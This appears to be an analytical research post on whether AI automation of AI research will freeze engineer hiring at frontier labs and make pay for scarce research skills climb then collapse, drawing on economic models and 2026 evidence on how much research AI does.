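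Uncertainty about when automation will arrive is a bigger problem for the predicted hiring freeze. Without severance, the most the lab can lose on a hire is $600,000, which happens if AI takes over the job just as the engineer becomes productive. If automation takes three years, the lab gains $1.4 million. A lab that thinks these two outcomes are equally likely should hire, because its expected gain is $400,000, even though it puts a 50% chance on automation arriving long before the 15-month threshold. Severance would turn this into an expected loss of $200,000. So a median forecast isn't enough to decide whether to hire, because the decision also depends heavily on the chance of a long delay. In August 2026, Halstead still put a 20% chance on the Automated Coder arriving after January 2035.

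The forecasts have also been too unstable to plan recruitment around. The change of model in December 2025 moved the date by more than twice the 15-month threshold, and much of that shift disappeared within a year. A lab that followed these forecasts closely would have slowed its hiring, resumed it and slowed it again. Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but a lab deciding whom to hire also has to allow for regulation and other delays.

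The most important assumption is probably that engineers become worthless to the lab once AI can code. OpenBrain keeps its engineers in March 2027 because they can manage AIs and have research taste. If an engineer's new work is worth more than $1.2 million a year, automating the old work gives the lab no reason to dismiss them or avoid hiring them. Engineers' output could also become more valuable in the months before full automation, as it does in Davidson's framework when AI does the other tasks. If its value rose eightfold, to $16 million a year, the threshold would be 6.5 months. The threshold can never fall below six months in this example because a new engineer takes that long to produce anything.

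A very fast takeoff also leaves little time for layoffs to save money. If OpenBrain had dismissed its engineers in March 2027 with six months' severance, the savings would have started in September. By then its AIs were making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, and a few months of engineers' pay would have mattered little.

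## Third prediction: pay for the scarcest skills climbs and then collapses

*AI 2027* doesn't mention pay at OpenBrain, but the most the company could sensibly offer its few people with excellent research taste presumably climbs steeply and then collapses within about a year. The third prediction is that something similar happens at real labs. As AI does more of the research, the tasks it can't do limit overall progress, so each person who can do them is worth more to the lab. That ends when AI learns those tasks too, or when so few of them remain that there are more than enough people to do them.

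### A worked example

Suppose research needs equal amounts of every task. A lab has 1,000 researchers and enough AI to do the work of 50,000 more. Without AI, the researchers would produce 1,000 units of research. The AI can only do the automated tasks, which are a share *s* of the total, so all the researchers move to the remaining tasks.

At *s* = 90%, the researchers concentrate on a tenth of the tasks and do ten times as much of each. Output is 10,000 units. The AI needs only 9,000 of its 50,000 units of capacity to do the other tasks at the same rate, so more AI capacity would add nothing. One more researcher would add 1/(1 − *s*) = 10 units of output. At *s* = 98%, output is 50,000 units and one more researcher would add 50.

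Output can't go above 51,000 units, the most work the people and the AI can do together. It reaches this ceiling at *s* = 50,000/51,000, or about 98.04%, where one more researcher adds 51 units. Past that point AI capacity limits output, and one more researcher adds only 1 unit.

This collapse happens while the lab still needs people, and with no fall in research output. At *s* = 99%, the lab needs 510 researchers for the tasks AI can't do. The other 490 do tasks that AI could also do, so an extra researcher is worth the same as an extra unit of AI capacity. The 510 can't hold out for higher pay, because any of the 490 could take their place.

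If each unit is worth $1 million a year to the lab, the ceiling on a researcher's pay goes from $1 million to $51 million and back to $1 million. (This assumes that the 50,000th unit of research is worth as much as the first, which is generous.)

The peak equals 1 plus the AI capacity per researcher. With ten times as much AI, it would be 501 units and would come when 99.8% of tasks are automated. More computing power therefore makes the peak higher and later, while faster automation makes it come sooner.

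### The race between automation and machine capacity

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially. People and machines are perfect substitutes on those tasks, but the tasks themselves are complements. If K is machine capacity and L is the number of people, people stop being scarce once the automated share reaches

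(K/L) / (1 + K/L).

With capacity worth 50 people for each person, this is 50/51, the 98.04% in the example. The elasticity of substitution σ doesn't affect this value, but it does affect the path up to it, and needing equal amounts of every task is the extreme case in which σ is zero. The table shows how many units one more researcher adds in the example, using the formula in Korinek and Suh with the σ of 0.3 from Jones and Tonetti and the σ of about 0.67 from Davidson.

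| Automated task share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 21.6 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 20 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| 98% | 50 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With Davidson's value, pay peaks at about 13 units rather than 51, when AI does 80% of the tasks rather than 98%, and then falls gradually. The sudden drop after the 51-unit peak comes mostly from assuming that research needs every task in fixed proportions. At 98%, people are only slightly scarcer than AI, and a slight shortage raises pay this much only if nothing can make up for it.

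Korinek and Suh give an example in which σ is 0.2 and machine capacity equals that of 10 workers for each human worker. Wages grow rapidly until machines do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%.

They also simulate four scenarios in which people save and machine capacity grows over time. Two end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task people can.

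| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Grow at about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Rapid at first, then slow, with some tasks always left to people | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

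This is a stated prediction of a rise and a collapse, but it concerns average wages, not the pay of lab staff. The rise in the baseline scenario is small because the simulated economy starts with machine capacity equivalent to only 4.6 people per person, too little for a steep climb. Wages don't collapse to zero, because a person still earns as much as a machine that does the same work. With the parameters in the simulations, that is about 36% of the starting wage.

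The outcome depends on whether machine capacity grows fast enough to keep people scarce. *Business as usual* and the bout of automation both leave a tail of tasks that machines never do, but wages collapse for a time only in the bout of automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes the general point that wages may fall if automation is too quick, even if it is never complete. With the parameters above and an unlimited tail of tasks, wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year, and grow fastest if it shrinks by 9% a year.

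A lab can probably add capital fast enough to offset automation for longer than an economy can. If the share of research tasks left to people halves every year, AI capacity per researcher has to roughly double every year to keep researchers scarce. An economy can't double its factories and machines that fast, but a lab can buy more chips and also find ways to run its models with less compute. This suggests that pay will peak higher and later at the labs than in the economy-wide simulations.

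Several extensions in Korinek and Suh change the wage path:

- Workers can differ in the most complex task they can do. A shrinking group at the top then earns more and more, while everyone whom machines have overtaken earns only what a machine earns. This is closer to the labs than the version with identical workers, and those with the most valuable skills lose the most when machines catch up with them.
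- A large set of tasks can become automatable before there are enough chips to automate them. Chips then earn very high returns. Wages fall while new chips replace people on those tasks, and rise again once the replacement is complete, which is the reverse of the usual order.
- Automated research can raise productivity so fast that wages recover after a collapse. But the workers who benefit in this version are those who produce goods, so it doesn't say that researchers' pay recovers.

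*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labour income doesn't necessarily collapse near full automation. In its benchmark model, income collapses only if the decline in human-only work outweighs the gains from AI making people more productive and from other improvements in what they work with. A lab's last few human tasks could therefore stay very well paid if their value rises faster than their number falls.

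### When displaced people can't move

Epoch AI's *GATE* has nearly the same production function. Each automated task can use people or "digital workers", tasks are complements, and with enough computing power AI can eventually do all of them. But *GATE* doesn't report a wage path. A single planner makes every investment decision in the model, and the paper lists wages and prices among the quantities it can't yet represent. The results so far are about investment and growth. For example, growth during automation is between 2 and 20 times its historical average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions.

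Any wage path is therefore derived, and it depends on which of two extreme assumptions about displaced workers the user selects. Under the first, they move to the remaining tasks without difficulty, which gives the rise and fall in the worked example. Under the second, each worker can do only one task and never works again once AI can do that task.

Suppose the lab's 1,000 researchers are specialists of this second kind. At an automated task share of 98%, only 20 still have work. Output is still 1,000 units, because each remaining task has as many people on it as it did at the start. One more person who could do the remaining tasks would add 50 units, as before. But AI capacity never becomes the limit, because the lab uses less than 1,000 of its 50,000 units. Each remaining specialist's value keeps rising, to 100 units at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, and drops to zero when AI learns that person's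 task.

Real researchers are somewhere between these extremes. If few of the lab's engineers can learn research taste, a handful of people could briefly earn extraordinary amounts, and the fall in average pay would hide several collapses at different dates.

### Why partial automation raises the value of the rest of the job

In the models so far, people become valuable because what they do is scarce. They can also become more valuable when AI takes over part of their job and they do the rest better as a result. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so a brilliant experiment with a serious bug in the code may be worth nothing. The title refers to the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the Challenger space shuttle.

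aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the steps:

1. A worker divides a fixed number of hours between *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it.
2. AI takes over *k* of the tasks at a fixed quality.
3. The worker spreads the same hours over the other *n* − *k* tasks and does each one better.
4. Those improvements multiply, so the worker's output can rise even if AI does its share slightly worse than the worker did.

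If AI does its tasks exactly as well as the worker did, output changes by a factor of [*n*/(*n* − *k*)]^(*n* − *k*). For a job with ten tasks, that factor is 2.6 when AI takes over one task, 32 for five tasks and 39 for six. These numbers are far too high for most jobs, since someone who spends ten times as long choosing an experiment won't choose one that is ten times as good. But some increase is plausible, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

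Once AI has taken over six tasks, the worker does each remaining task 2.5 times as well as before. By the same formula, giving more tasks to AI that only matches the worker's original standard then starts to lower output. To avoid this, AI has to do the seventh task about 5% better than the worker originally did, and the tenth task ten times as well. Focusing on fewer tasks thus protects workers for a while, because it raises the standard AI has to meet.

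Employers have an incentive to automate the last task in a job, which works against this protection. As aleximas points out in an essay, automating that task saves the whole salary, while automating one task of twenty leaves the employer still needing the worker. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that such workers become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

The second is that the research itself speeds up. In the worked example, raising the automated share from 90% to 91% adds 1,111 units, as much as hiring about 111 researchers. Raising it from 97% to 98% adds 16,667 units, as much as hiring about 500. A lab gains more from automating a bottleneck skill when that skill is better paid. Jones and Tonetti build a similar order into their model, in which machines next take over the tasks with the highest labour costs, according to a summary of their talk from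 Princeton (2026).

*O-Ring Automation* therefore supports the climb more directly than the collapse. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans says the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. The worker may contribute more than ever, but the employer has a better alternative to keeping them. Negotiated pay could then start to fall before AI does the task, because the lab can threaten to wait for the AI.

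Gans also describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how AI's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the tasks that take less expertise, fewer people qualify for the job that remains, and wages can rise while employment falls. If it removes the tasks that take the most expertise, more people qualify, and wages can fall while employment rises. For a researcher who spends half their time coding, the effect depends on whether coding takes more or less expertise than the rest of the job.

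### Two peaks in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model gives the clearest account of the order in which lab staff would stop being scarce. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), which describes the model, divides takeoff into three stages.

The first stage, the automation of coding, ends with the Automated Coder. The model starts from the trend in METR's time horizon, then adjusts it for growth in computing power and labour and for AI's contribution to research. The second stage, the automation of research taste, ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers, until it is far better than people at nearly everything or a lack of computing power slows progress.

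The description doesn't discuss pay. But it implies two peaks, one for engineers and a later one for people with taste.

Engineers' value should peak during the first stage. While AI does most of the coding but not all of it, every experiment has to wait for the engineers who can do the rest. The peak is probably much lower than the worked example suggests, because extra code only helps a lab that has the computing power to run extra experiments. By the end of the stage, engineers' coding skills have lost their value, but their taste and ability to manage AIs have not.

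People with research taste gain from the same event, because taste is worth more when automated coding lets the lab run more experiments. In the model, AI's taste then improves, and AI replaces the researchers it is better than, starting with those who have the least taste. The model's default settings give a researcher in the top 0.1% about 3.7 times the taste of a typical one, so the typical researcher's value should collapse well before the best researcher's. By the third stage, people are no longer the bottleneck in any of the model's research, and the speed of that stage makes little difference to researchers' pay.

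*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* names three main influences on how long the second stage lasts, and so on the gap between the two collapses:

- **How much automated coding speeds up research.** A larger speed-up shortens the gap. A shortage of experiment compute lengthens it.
- **How good AI's taste already is when coding is automated.** If taste has kept pace with coding, little remains to be automated.
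- **How quickly AI's taste improves.** This is the extra value per experiment that AI gains from a given amount of further progress.

The first of these has opposite effects on the height and length of the peak. Suppose the second stage needs as much progress as a lab would have made in three years without AI, and the value of taste is proportional to the speed of research. If automated coding doubles the speed, the stage lasts 18 months and the ceiling on pay doubles. If it triples the speed, the stage lasts a year and the ceiling triples. In both cases, a researcher could earn up to three years' worth of pay at the old ceiling over the whole stage. This calculation is rough because it ignores that human taste gradually loses value as AI's taste improves.

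The forecasts suggest a gap of a few years at most, but they are very uncertain. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's medians for the two milestones were about a year apart, though the gap between two medians isn't the same as the median gap. Lifland gave a 30% chance that the second and third stages together would take less than a year and a 60% chance that they would take less than three years. If the project's November 2026 forecast is right and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the gap can't be much more than a year unless labs had already automated coding by late 2026.

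Kokotajlo also guessed that AI's taste would start to improve significantly once AI sped up coding tenfold or more. If so, the peaks would overlap, and researchers with average taste could lose value while the last engineers were still gaining it.

### Research teams that grow and then shrink

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) derives a similar rise and fall in the size of a research team. The model has a leader with fixed judgement, who directs team members to carry out the work. Better AI makes the work cheaper, so the leader has more of it done, but AI also does a growing share. Team size is the amount of work multiplied by the share that people do, and it can rise and then fall at most once.

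If people can in principle be replaced on every task except the leader's, the team peaks when the automated task share reaches

s* = (β − r) / [β(1 − r)].

Here *r* is the cost of AI relative to a person on the same task, and β measures how much output responds to more work under the same leader. Fourie draws both from ranges of plausible values and gets a median threshold of 0.91, with a 90% interval from 0.75 to 0.97. This share counts only tasks for which researchers have adopted AI.

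With the benchmark values of 0.6 for β and 0.10 for *r*, the threshold is about 0.93. At that point, the team is 6.5 times its original size. It is still 4.2 times its original size when AI does 98% of the tasks, but falls to zero at 100%. Most of the fall therefore comes after 98%, and a lab still growing at 90% automation would be consistent with the model.

The model holds the price of team members' work fixed, so it doesn't predict how their pay changes. If a lab couldn't find more people, the same growth in demand would raise their pay instead of their number. With the benchmark values, the surplus left for the leader after paying for the work grows as AI improves and ends up about 32 times as large as without AI. It never falls, because the model assumes AI never acquires judgement. Applied to a lab, this implies that pay climbs and then collapses for people who carry out research,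 but climbs without collapsing for people who direct it. The AI Futures Model implies a collapse for people who direct research too, because it also automates taste.

Fourie dates the team-size peak by converting METR's time horizons into the share of research tasks AI can do. The median date is 2027.2, or early 2027, if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough (90% interval 2026.4 to 2028.1). It is 2028.5 if adoption and publication take another six months to two years (90% interval 2027.4 to 2029.6). If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of tasks, there is only about a 50% chance of any peak.

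We shouldn't treat 2027 or 2028 as a forecast for frontier labs. The dates apply to academic work in theoretical computer science and in algebra and number theory, the only two of the thirty fields whose sampled articles showed no physical work. The first peaks should also appear in five other fields: computer science applications, geometry and topology, statistics and probability, political science, and statistical physics. Artificial intelligence is among the thirty fields but isn't one of these seven. With the benchmark values, a field's teams shrink only if its human-only task share is below 7.4%. Teams in other fields grow towards a limit.

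There is also no sign of the rise yet. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints through the end of 2025 and found no detectable relation between exposure to AI and the number of authors per paper. This is weak evidence against the model, because few researchers used coding agents before the end of 2025, and any effect on published papers would appear later than the use itself. In early 2026, 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed used them regularly.

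### Whether a rise in pay is evidence of a coming collapse

Rising pay for scarce skills doesn't by itself show that a collapse will follow, because the first and third predictions look the same until pay peaks. If one more researcher adds ten units because AI does 90% of the tasks, we can't tell from that whether AI will ever do the other 10%. Korinek and Suh use the same production function to get both wages that rise forever and wages that collapse, changing only how many very complex tasks there are.

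*GATE* includes a version of this problem in an optional setting for uncertainty. Investors consider several possible curves relating computing power to automation, all identical up to some point. One continues to full automation, and the others level off before reaching it. Investors can rule out a curve only after the economy has passed the point where that curve levels off. Anyone trying to infer a collapse from high salaries is in the same position.

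The climb could also last for decades, since weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, according to the summary from Princeton. And a rise followed by a fall isn't guaranteed even in models that allow for one. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, find that the effect of automation on wages is ambiguous. In their model, AI makes workers in physical jobs more productive, but people displaced from intellectual work also crowd into those jobs. Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that wages often rise and then fall, depending on the parameters, but that this is not a prediction.

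The best reply is that these models link pay to other things we can measure. Fourie proposes first establishing from evaluations and surveys that the automated task share has passed the threshold, and only then checking whether teams have started to shrink. The same approach works for pay. High salaries when 30% of tasks are automated would be poor evidence of an approaching peak, and would need a different explanation from high salaries at 90%.

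If the AI Futures Model is right, engineers' pay should weaken while pay for research taste is still rising, and typical researchers should see their pay weaken before the best ones do. In the worked example, extra researchers add a lot before the peak and extra AI capacity adds nothing, but after the peak an extra researcher adds no more than an extra unit of AI. People with the scarce skill also start spending time on work that AI could do. None of these signs would prove that the remaining tasks will be automated, but together they would be much harder to explain by ordinary competition for talent.

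Contracts could show whether labs expect the value of scarce skills to collapse. Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million a year now. If the lab expects that value to fall to $1 million a year after 18 months, the most it would pay for four years of work is about $78 million. If it expects the value to last, the most it would pay is $200 million. A lab that expects a collapse should therefore offer a lot immediately and guarantee little for later years. Outsiders don't know what any researcher is worth to a lab, so they can't infer its expectations from the total alone, but the timing of the payments might help.

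The prediction is easier to refute by showing that pay never climbed. Suppose AI did 80% or 90% of research tasks and labs competed for the people who did the rest, but those people's pay still hadn't risen. Then human skills probably wouldn't be what limited the research, and those people would have no scarcity premium to lose when AI took over the remaining tasks.

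## Where the predictions differ, and how much research AI was doing by late 2026

Whether pay should already have risen depends on how much of the research AI does, as do most other effects on hiring and pay. The table below shows the direction each prediction implies at three levels of the automated task share, the fraction of tasks that AI does without a human. Each cell lists the directions for a low share (under about half), a high share (about half to 90%) and a near-complete share (above 90%), in that order.

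| | People move to work AI can't do | Engineer hiring stops early | Pay for scarce skills climbs, then collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | up, up, up | up, flat, down | up, up, down |
| Engineer hiring | up, up, flat | slowing, stopped, layoffs | up, down, stopped |
| Junior hiring | up, flat, flat | down, stopped, stopped | flat, down, stopped |
| Typical technical pay | up, up, up | flat, flat, down | up, down, down |
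| Top technical pay | up, up, up | up, up, down | up, steeply up, down |
| Gap between top and typical pay | flat, flat, flat | wider, wider, unclear | wider, much wider, narrower |

Nearly all of these entries are derived, and the row for junior staff is probably the weakest. Inexperienced recruits take longest to become useful, so a lab that expects early automation should stop hiring them first. They also tend to have the least research taste, so they would lose value first if taste is what remains scarce. But if labs mainly need people to check AI's work, it is unclear how much inexperience matters.

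The middle column also depends on when the lab expects AI to take over the remaining tasks, which the automated task share doesn't capture. A lab that has automated 30% of its tasks and is sure of full automation within a year should have stopped hiring engineers already, while a lab at 80% that expects the last fifth to take a decade should still be hiring.

Under all three predictions, total staff rises when AI does a low share of a lab's research, and top pay rises whether that share is low or high. So if AI does less than half of the research, fast headcount growth and bigger offers to the best researchers don't help distinguish the predictions.

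Engineer hiring is more useful, because only one of the three predictions has it slowing while AI does a small share of the research. To separate the other two, we'd want to know the gap between top and typical pay once AI does a large share. That gap should stay about the same if people can move to the remaining work, and grow a lot if they can't.

### What the share of AI-written code measures

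The labs have published figures for how much of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A year later, Amodei said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on most teams at Anthropic, though he didn't think this reduced the need for engineers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that by May 2026 people building AI increasingly had it write the tests and check the code too. He concluded that AI could now automate a major component of AI research and development.

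A 90% share of code is a long way from 90% of engineering, partly because each contributor at Anthropic now merges eight times as much code as before. If AI wrote 90% of that, people wrote the other 10%, which is 0.8 times as much as each of them used to write in total. In this example, AI has mostly added code rather than replaced the code people wrote. (At a 98% share, people would write only 0.16 times as much as before, so the exact share matters a lot here.)

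Some of the added code is also worth little, because people ask AI for charts, test tools and cleaned-up versions of old programs that they wouldn't have spent an afternoon on themselves.

AI that did all of the coding would automate only half of a researcher's work under Kwa's assumption, or a third of software engineering by Narayanan's estimate.

Finally, a line of AI-written code can involve a lot of human work or none. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a scale that makes this distinction. (O*NET is a US database of jobs and the tasks they involve.) Epoch AI split the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they emerge, and rated how far AI automates each one:

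| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a human does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a human supervising and approving |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

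AI could write nearly all the code for a task rated 3, but only tasks rated 5 clearly count towards the automated task share as the takeoff models use it. So a lab could have AI writing nearly all of its code and still have few tasks rated 5.

Human review still caught many problems in AI-written code, at least in early 2026. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on a popular coding benchmark. More recent models are surely better, but a change can still pass the tests without being good enough to use.

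### Tests of whole research projects

A more informative test is to give AI a research problem and see how much of it the AI can solve. A program usually scores the result, as in a benchmark that compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests leave out much of research, including choosing hypotheses and recognising that an approach has failed.

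Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, so one acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research.

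Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do all the work of getting from a research question to a publishable paper. They obtained the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but hadn't yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model usage, further credits for chips, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

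The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They proposed directions similar to the ones the human authors had taken, then dropped them after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The agents consulted AI reviewers dozens of times, and these reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

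Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped lead the study, are well known for expecting slow change, as they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They released the reviews, and the agents' logs for any paper that was already public, so others can check.

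A more basic objection is that the human authors had months and the agents had six days, in which few people could write a good NeurIPS paper. But a lack of time or money doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

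Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases where agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model after its initial training, saving researchers several weeks. So some real research tasks at the labs are probably already close to a 5 on Epoch AI's scale, especially those that make existing systems faster or cheaper.

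Two rejected papers aren't enough to show that AI's ability to do research depends on whether success is easy to check. Finding a new method may be hard for AI even when it's easy to tell whether the method works.

All of these tests also lag behind the best models. Clark gives METR's time horizon, at 50% reliability, as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for the best model of 2024 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Projects that take people months are still far beyond that horizon, but at that rate of growth a result from the summer could be out of date by the winter. METR's own evaluators have trouble keeping up, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

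### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

If AI were doing a large share of the research, we'd expect the research to be going faster. The most striking evidence that research is going faster comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

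This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research was going seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write working programs. Most of OpenAI's earlier progress came from that stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Loss had therefore been falling unusually slowly for a period of fast progress, so almost any renewed improvement in pretraining would look dramatic by comparison.

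The bend in the trend around March 2026 could also have happened without help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power produced gains all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around that time as two years of research coming to fruition together.

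The losses of individual models give this some support. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could already reach that level a year earlier by spending more on a larger model. The way loss was measured could also explain part of the bend. OpenAI says the sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the score.

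But a backlog can only be cleared once, so if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, gw's explanation will look much less plausible. For now, the data show that something at OpenAI sped up a lot in 2026, but they are very little evidence of who or what was doing the work.

### How much AI speeds up lab staff

Estimates of AI's effect on lab staff exist mainly for Anthropic, and they vary by about a factor of six. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the median estimate in its staff survey was that AI doubled productivity, and individual answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% increase. By April, the reported uplift was fourfold. In October, staff who voted in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

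These figures shouldn't carry much weight. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. People are also bad at this kind of estimate. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

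An accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work could still overstate the benefit. METR (2026) designed a survey of AI users that separates how much faster people do their tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes. Speed can rise much more than value if people take on extra tasks just because AI is quick at them.

Kwa's model estimates productivity from code output rather than by asking staff. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, the eightfold rise in code makes each Anthropic researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The result barely changes across a fairly wide range of elasticities. If half of the code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and each researcher is twice as productive.

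The lab as a whole speeds up less than its researchers, because they still have to wait for chips to run experiments. In April, Anthropic said AI was far from doubling its overall rate of progress. In August, it said AI had "not yet" sped up progress "by a factor of 2", although Brinsa reports that its private central estimate was just below 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible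 for about 80% of the increase.

The factor of 2 is based partly on a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic wouldn't let it publish, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but much less sure about the 80%. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, which fits the view that AI is responsible. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

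nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread to which the blogger added after METR's report, gives a different explanation. OpenAI's benchmark scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's trend bent by about the same amount a year later. Perhaps it was the same change in training, arriving late.

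METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but judges that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The benchmark trend alone can't settle whether METR is right, because nostalgebraist's explanation also implies a lasting increase in the rate of progress, as happened at OpenAI.

### What range of automation fits

These measures can be roughly converted into a share of tasks automated by using Davidson's limits on the gain from automating a share *x* of tasks, 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)^3. METR's central estimate is that progress is 2 times as fast as before and that 80% of the increase is due to AI, so AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8. The same calculation gives factors of 1.24 and 2.6 for the slower and faster rates that METR would not have found surprising.

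The conversion also needs an assumption about compute. In the middle column below, progress is proportional to research labour. In the last column, it is proportional to the square root of research labour, because experiments also need chips.

| Speed-up due to AI | Task share if only labour matters | Task share if compute matters as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 7–19% | 13–35% |
| 1.8 | 18–44% | 32–69% |
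| 2.6 | 27–62% | 47–85% |

The middle row gives a wide range, about 20% to 70%. The true share is probably lower than the conversion suggests, because the conversion treats every gain as if it came from fully automated tasks. Most of METR's evidence is about AI helping people, which can speed up research without fully automating any task. AI was already helping a bit during METR's baseline period, though, which raises the answer slightly.

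The speed of progress doesn't rule out that the share is already above 90%. If compute is a severe bottleneck and progress rises only with the cube root of labour, automating 90% of tasks could make progress as little as 2.2 times as fast, which is close to what METR found.

The case against 90% rests on how AI performs without human help. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This finding is consistent with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed, and is more up to date than their tests because METR's interviews ran until late October and covered work with unreleased models.

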